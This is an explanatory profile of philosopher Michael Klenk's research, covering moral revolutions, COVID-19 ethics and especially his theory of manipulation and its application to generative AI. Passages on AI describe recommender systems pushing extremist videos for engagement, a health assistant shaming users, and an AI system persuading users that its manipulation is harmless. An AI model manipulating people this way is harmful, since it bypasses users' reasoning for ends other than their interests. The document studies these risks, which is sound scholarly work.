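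Attitudes to farm animals are still changing. Vaccines and antibiotics made factory farming possible. Industrial farms keep the animals out of sight, but activists use cameras and social media to show how they live. Meat production in Europe and North America has grown since the 1960s, even as concern for animals has increased. Good meat substitutes might make it easier for people to act on that concern.

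The plough has the best statistical evidence but fits the definition worst. Economists found that societies which traditionally farmed with ploughs have less equal gender norms today than those which used hoes and digging sticks. In plough societies, fewer women have paid jobs, own firms or sit in parliament. The effect is small, but it remains after the economists account for income, religion and many other factors. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with childcare, so men did most of it, and the customs that grew around this division of labour outlasted it. Since nobody knows what the norms were before the plough, Hopster and colleagues can show that societies diverged but not that any of them had a revolution.

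From the four cases they derive five roles for technology:

- It opens up actions that people could not take before, as pistols did for tradesmen.
- It changes what an action costs, as good meat substitutes would for people who already have qualms about meat.
- It destabilises an established norm, sometimes without putting a new one in its place.
- It creates a "moral niche", a setting in which some norms survive more easily than others, as the plough did.
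- It gives campaigners and their opponents a tool.

Elizabeth O'Neill drafted this part of the paper and Klenk contributed substantially to it. The roles are probably more useful than the label "revolution", which the nine authors themselves found hard to apply. The nine were Hopster, O'Neill, Klenk, Chirag Arora, Charlie Blunden, Cecilie Eriksen, Lily Frank, Hermann and Steffen Steinert.

Seven of the nine also wrote a survey of the philosophical literature, *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill et al., 2022), this time with Klenk as first author. They found that philosophers use quite different criteria for a moral revolution, such as how radical, deep, widespread or novel the change is. The proposed causes range from contradictions within a moral code to art and economic conditions.

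*Not a Good Fix* (2025), another paper on Klenk's PhilPeople list, returns to metaethics with a discussion of Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of constitutivism, on which some kinds of thing set their own standard of goodness. A knife, for example, is good if it cuts well. The paper presents value change, like disagreement, as something theories of value ought to explain, and concludes that constitutivism does not do so satisfactorily. Power stations illustrate the difficulty, because engineers now judge them partly by their sustainability although they are still the same kind of thing.

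### Two papers on the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, governments hoped that tracing apps, which warn people who have been near an infected person, would let them replace general lockdowns with quarantine for those at risk. In *Ethics of digital contact tracing and COVID-19* (2020), Klenk and Hein Duijf of VU Amsterdam argued that the developers risked solving the wrong problem, because the group who go free must be fairly composed as well as large. An app that can clear only people who own a recent phone, for example, might release most of the population and still keep the same poorer people at home each time. Klenk and Duijf identified several risks of this sort that policymakers and developers could check for.

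One objection is that the question of whether the apps worked should have been settled before the question of fairness. According to *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, the World Health Organization warned in 2020 that there were no established methods for assessing whether digital tracing worked. If an app cannot identify who is safe, it matters little whether it releases a fair mix of people. This limits the practical use of Klenk and Duijf's proposal, but their point would still apply to any app that did work.

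In *COVID-19, uncertainty, and moral experiments* (2021), Klenk and Van de Poel considered the choice between saving lives by lockdown and protecting livelihoods. Policymakers did not know what their measures would do and were unsure how to weigh life against freedom. Klenk and Van de Poel advised them to try out policies as "moral experiments" instead of deliberating until they had found the right answer. They argued that such experiments would give people relevant experiences and so make their moral judgements more reliable.

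But people can live through the same events and still disagree about what was right. Greenhalgh (2021), in *Moral uncertainty*, applied several moral theories to her mother's death from COVID-19 and found that they led to different conclusions about the best course of action. An experiment can show what a lockdown does to people, but they have to rely on the moral judgements they already have to learn from it whether the lockdown was justified.

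### Recurring collaborators

Klenk's co-authors outside the work on manipulation come mainly from two places, the Utrecht doctoral programme and Delft.

| Collaborator | Shared setting | Joint work outside manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Jeroen Hopster | Utrecht, then ESDiT | Paper on Michael Ruse and edited volume (2020), moral revolutions and technomoral revolutions (2022), conceptual disruption (2023) |
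| Julia Hermann | Utrecht, then ESDiT | Edited volume (2020), technomoral revolutions (2022) |
| Hanno Sauer | Utrecht, as co-supervisor | Moral progress (2021) |
| Ibo van de Poel | Delft, including ESDiT | Moral experiments (2021) |
| Martin Sand | Delft, including ESDiT | Prize-winning essay (2019) |
| Hein Duijf | None documented | Contact tracing (2020) |

Hopster is Klenk's most frequent collaborator in this group. He finished his Utrecht doctorate in 2019 and then became a researcher in ESDiT, according to 4TU.Ethics' *Jeroen Hopster*. Hermann also moved from the Utrecht group to ESDiT and joined its management board. Klenk therefore made the shift from moral knowledge to moral change partly together with his Utrecht colleagues.

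## The theory of manipulation, its use for AI and its funding

Klenk turned to manipulation after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target campaign messages. In *Manipulation and the ethics of generative AI*, an interview for TU Delft (Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum, 2024), he said that the news was full of stories about manipulation on social media but philosophers had hardly discussed it. Social media also sometimes distracted him from his work. He wanted to understand what makes an influence manipulative before blaming the platforms, and he studied that question at Stanford and St Gallen on his 2019 fellowship.

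He had planned an international workshop there, but the pandemic ruled it out. He put the budget towards an open-access book instead, *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), which he edited with Fleur Jongepier of Radboud University Nijmegen. Its twenty chapters discuss what online manipulation is, how it might threaten autonomy and meaning in life, what political and emotional harm it does, and how to regulate it. The contributors discussed their drafts in ten online sessions. The editors complain that writers on technology often just assert that a product is manipulative and then assume that it must be wrong.

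One contributor, Anne Barnhill, doubted that philosophers help most by supplying definitions. She would ask what worries people when they call an online influence manipulative, and whether that feature is bad. In their survey chapter *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) left open whether all cases of manipulation have anything in common. In his own work since then, Klenk has mostly assumed that a single definition is worth looking for.

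### The indifference view

Klenk defines manipulation as purposeful influence in which the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain why the influencer chose a particular method. He explains this most plainly in a blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024).

For Klenk, manipulative influence must have a purpose. A very tall person who intimidates others without trying to is not manipulating them, whereas someone who shouts "Hold the door!" wants a particular effect. A function is enough, even without a conscious intention. Some websites make it easy to subscribe and tiresome to cancel, a design known as a roach motel. Its function is to keep customers paying, which explains why the site has it, whatever any individual designer intended.

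Manipulators also choose their means because they are effective. That alone is not wrong, since a passenger who yells to warn a driver does the same. But people who persuade honestly choose their words at least partly to show the listener a reason to believe, want, feel or do something. This aim plays no decisive part in a manipulator's choice.

Klenk borrows his hardest case from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician gives voters sound arguments, but only because she has worked out that arguments win votes. If slogans worked better, she would use them instead. She deceives nobody and appeals to reason throughout, yet on the indifference view she acts manipulatively, because she does not choose her arguments for their value as reasons.

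YouTube's "watch next" recommendations are a simpler case. The system selects videos that keep people watching. If it offers someone an extremist video, it does so because the video is likely to hold that person's attention, regardless of whether they have any reason to watch it. The system will sometimes recommend something valuable, but for Klenk this makes no more difference than the soundness of the politician's arguments.

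Klenk called this feature carelessness in earlier work, including *(Online) manipulation* (2021), and has also called it negligence. He gave up "carelessness" because it made readers think of lazy people, whereas a schemer like Shakespeare's Iago plans with great care. Iago is indifferent only to whether Othello sees genuine reasons. Klenk compares this indifference with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar wants people to believe something false but a bullshitter does not care what is true.

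### Acting manipulatively and being manipulated

The indifference view is about the influencer. Klenk developed a separate account of the person being influenced in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, his own chapter of the 2022 volume. There he argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Suppose that Desdemona really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it. If a bad dream had led him to the same belief, the result would be tragic, but he would not have been manipulated.

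The words "in the right way" exclude some cases. In one, which Klenk takes from David Enoch, a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar that contains only a piano, and she comes to love playing it. An injustice led to her passion, but nobody would call the passion manipulated. Klenk suggests that the injustice must be essential, meaning that the person would not have formed the attitude in similar circumstances without it. By this test, the politician's voters may not have been manipulated, since an honest candidate with the same arguments could have convinced them.

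Klenk concludes that technology can manipulate people even if machines have no minds, because an injustice does not need a culprit with intentions. He also extends the account to oppression. Martha Nussbaum described an Indian woman, Vasanti, who after years in an abusive marriage thought abuse was a normal part of a woman's life. Klenk regards such attitudes as manipulated, even when the person sincerely endorses them.

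Flirting and experiments on consenting subjects are harder to fit into the account. Klenk replies that if they involve manipulation, they also involve some injustice, perhaps a trivial one. This reply makes the account difficult to refute, because a defender can always look for a smaller injustice.

He also appeals to evolution. In an unpublished experiment with two colleagues, participants agreed that stories like Othello's were cases of manipulation but disagreed about whether the reason was deception, harm, unconscious influence or the victim's being played. Klenk argues that social animals should be good at noticing when others cheat them, so most people's judgements about manipulation are unlikely to be wrong, and a shared element of injustice would explain these judgements. The argument is awkward for him because recognising an injustice takes moral judgement, and he had argued in his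 thesis that evolution cannot show that our moral faculties are reliable, as it perhaps can for our eyesight.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known rival definition of manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that its targets are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They hold that online manipulation harms people chiefly by undermining their autonomy.

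Klenk's main objection is that people often know they are being manipulated. House hunters may realise that the estate agent baked cookies to make the place smell like home, and users notice when they are stuck in a "roach motel", a design that is easy to enter but hard to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) adds the examples of nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intention, but a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting one and about trying to get it.

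Klenk also has a moral objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. If that view is right, exposing manipulation ends it, which suggests that potential victims should learn to spot it, but Klenk would rather regulate the people who manipulate.

The hidden-influence view still has one clear advantage over the indifference view, because it explains more directly why manipulation would threaten autonomy. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, a hidden influence threatens it by preventing that reflection. Klenk doubts that manipulation and loss of autonomy are necessarily connected, and points out that researchers have yet to confirm the link empirically.

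### The dispute over algorithmic transparency

Regulators often ask companies to explain how their algorithms reach decisions. In *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), Wang argued that such openness can be manipulative. People who learn what a credit-scoring algorithm rewards may adapt their behaviour to it and come to treat the company's standard as a fixed norm. Wang understood manipulation as a deliberate effort to exploit the target's vulnerabilities.

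In 2023, Klenk accepted that transparency can be manipulative but rejected defining manipulation by the exploitation of vulnerabilities, which he argued is neither necessary nor sufficient. Perfectly rational and all-knowing people would have no vulnerabilities, but someone could still try to influence them without caring about their reasons, though the attempt would do little harm. On his account, a lender manipulates customers if it explains its algorithm only to satisfy the law and win their trust, and not to show them whether the system deserves it, even if the explanation is accurate.

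In 2024, Franke raised a political worry about both accounts. He had already argued that people can reasonably differ about whether such manipulation is bad. He now drew on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from external constraints, and positive liberty, which is living as one's "higher self" would choose. Berlin warned that rulers can abuse the idea of positive liberty by claiming to know what people really want. Klenk had written that companies should improve users' ability to make decisions by revealing reasons to them. Franke thought this would indirectly promote positive liberty, with the same danger.

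In *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (2024), Klenk answers that revealing reasons mostly means giving people good information, which fits negative liberty better. Telling customers that an algorithm determines their credit rating is no use if they don't know what a credit rating is. He adds that his ideal concerns how people form beliefs and desires, not which ones they should have. Calling an explanation manipulative also doesn't show that the state should forbid it, since manipulation may sometimes be permissible.

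Klenk's point about process is his best answer. His point about information is weaker, because a company has to make some assumptions about customers' interests to decide what would be a reason for them. At the end of the reply, Klenk himself suggests that people who depend on one another may owe each other more than accurate information and non-interference. This idea leads towards his current project, but it also strengthens Franke's worry.

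### Too many manipulators?

Dressing well for a job interview is a standard test case for theories of manipulation. Klenk uses it against the idea that manipulation is any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, since dressing up fits that description but hardly seems manipulative. The case is also awkward for his own view, because an applicant who wears a suit purely because suits impress interviewers has a purpose, chooses her means for their effect, and isn't trying to reveal any reason to hire her.

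Klenk has tentatively suggested that revealing reasons need not be a person's only or even main motive, as long as that motive would still guide the choice in a range of other circumstances. This clears of manipulation an applicant who dresses up partly to show that she takes the job seriously, but not one who would wear whatever worked. Klenk could accept that the second applicant manipulates the interviewers in a trivial and permissible way. But he told Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum that manipulation is never morally neutral, which seems too strong a claim about choosing clothes for an interview.

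Similarly, he admits that every generative AI system might turn out to be manipulative, which would make the definition useless for telling legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

Klenk and his readers also disagree about what the view requires of a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as revised in March 2026, groups him with philosophers who define manipulation by the manipulator's mindset, and describes his manipulator as negligent about whether an influence reveals reasons. Klenk insists that no intention is necessary. The encyclopedia's reading fits his earlier vocabulary, since only someone with a mind can be negligent in the ordinary sense, but his later talk of functions doesn't imply a mind. Even so, the politician chooses her arguments because of her motives, while a system makes a recommendation because of what engineers built it to do. Klenk's formula covers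 both cases, but an investigator would need quite different evidence for each.

Klenk's first idea for detecting indifference is to compare what an influencer did with what they would have done if they had wanted to reveal reasons. A difference would be a sign of manipulation. This might work for a recommender system, but it would miss the politician, who would have given the same arguments either way.

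### Designing generative AI that does not manipulate

In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024), Klenk applies the Delft method of designing for values to systems that produce text and images. He starts from the premise that these systems can influence people effectively, automatically and on a large scale. In an interview for the Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation* (2022), he said that manipulation by AI is not morally worse in itself but might affect people's lives more, and that researchers would have to find out whether it does.

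The conceptual questions are how to recognise manipulation, how to align a system with the resulting criteria, and when and why manipulation is wrong. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that tells a user to be ashamed of ordering a certain meal. Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition, and so does the remedy. A disclaimer might solve the problem if manipulation has to be hidden, but not if open pressure also counts.

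Klenk thinks a simple filter for manipulative wording would not work either, because a sentence like "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or an innocent conversation. He also argues against Noggle's proposal that manipulators intend to trick people into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. For example, some software tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the one that sells most, so the owner may end up using a manipulative design without intending to trick anyone.

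The empirical questions concern what the people affected regard as manipulation, how they judge it morally, and how much weight designers should give to their opinions. Klenk was working on one such case with a team at Erasmus University that was building an AI assistant for couples who want to have a child, to help them eat well and exercise. The researchers interviewed prospective users about manipulation. The users' answers cannot settle whether manipulation is harmful, because an AI system might persuade its users that it is not.

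At the design stage, developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers. This helps prevent manipulation only if the raters can recognise it, and Klenk doubts that they can do so reliably. He therefore wants developers to keep monitoring systems after release, since manipulation may begin only then.

Klenk assumed in the paper that applications like ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output towards goals other than predicting text, and he treated systems tuned for effective influence as a future possibility. This was too cautious even then, because, as he also describes, developers had already used human rankings to train language models to give answers that people prefer. Training a model to give preferred answers is not the same as training it to persuade, but the goal already concerns the model's effect on people.

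### From indifference to deliberative care

Two grants have since funded Klenk's research into whether people can wrong others by failing to help them think. The first, from the Humboldt Foundation, paid for his Munich project from December 2024 to November 2025. According to LMU Munich's *A Relational Ethics of Manipulation*, most theories treat manipulation as wrong because it interferes with a person's agency. Klenk set out to show that it can also do harm through omission, for example when someone withholds the honest feedback or support that another person needs to become autonomous. He planned to study manipulation between parents, friends and lovers, and to ask whether relationships with AI systems can create obligations too.

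The second project, CareNow, is much larger. TU Delft's *Michael Klenk and Giacomo Marangoni receive ERC Starting Grant* (2024) announced the award in September 2024 and listed the value of these grants as €1.5 million over five years. The EU's database lists Delft as the host. The University of Technology Nuremberg's *ERC Starting Grant ‚CareNow!‘* gives the project's dates as 2026 to 2031.

Klenk starts CareNow from the idea that people depend on one another and on technology to think well. CORDIS's *Rethinking manipulation in a social world* calls this deliberative dependency. He argues that existing theories instead treat people as solitary thinkers who reason well if others leave them alone. From this dependency he infers a duty of deliberative care, which is to safeguard the conditions under which other people can reason and decide well. He hopes to use this duty to define manipulation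 in a way that covers social systems and technology, and to explain why manipulation matters more in some contexts than in others. The intended uses include legal rules such as the EU's AI Act.

On the indifference view, a person has to influence someone to manipulate them. A friend who stays silent when honest advice is needed, and wants nothing from the silence, does not meet that condition but may still fail in deliberative care. The new duty can therefore apply to institutions that neglect people's ability to think, even if they don't push people towards anything. It also makes the problem of the interview suit more pressing, because if neglect is enough for manipulation, the term will cover even more cases. Klenk will then need to say how much care people owe each other and who owes it.

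According to the University of Technology Nuremberg, the project combines this theory with experiments on how people perceive and judge influence in real situations. Jongepier and Klenk warned in 2022 that surveys of lay opinion may reveal little if manipulation is a technical concept that takes expertise to understand. Experiments could still show whether people's judgements depend on indifference, concealment or something else.

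Klenk has published little on deliberative care so far. In June 2026 his PhilPeople publication list, which may be incomplete, included neither a paper on it nor the book on manipulation that he had hoped to have in manuscript by the end of 2024. The list included a forthcoming handbook chapter on trash-talking in sport, in which he uses the ethics of influence to place opponents' insults somewhere between cheating and harmless banter.
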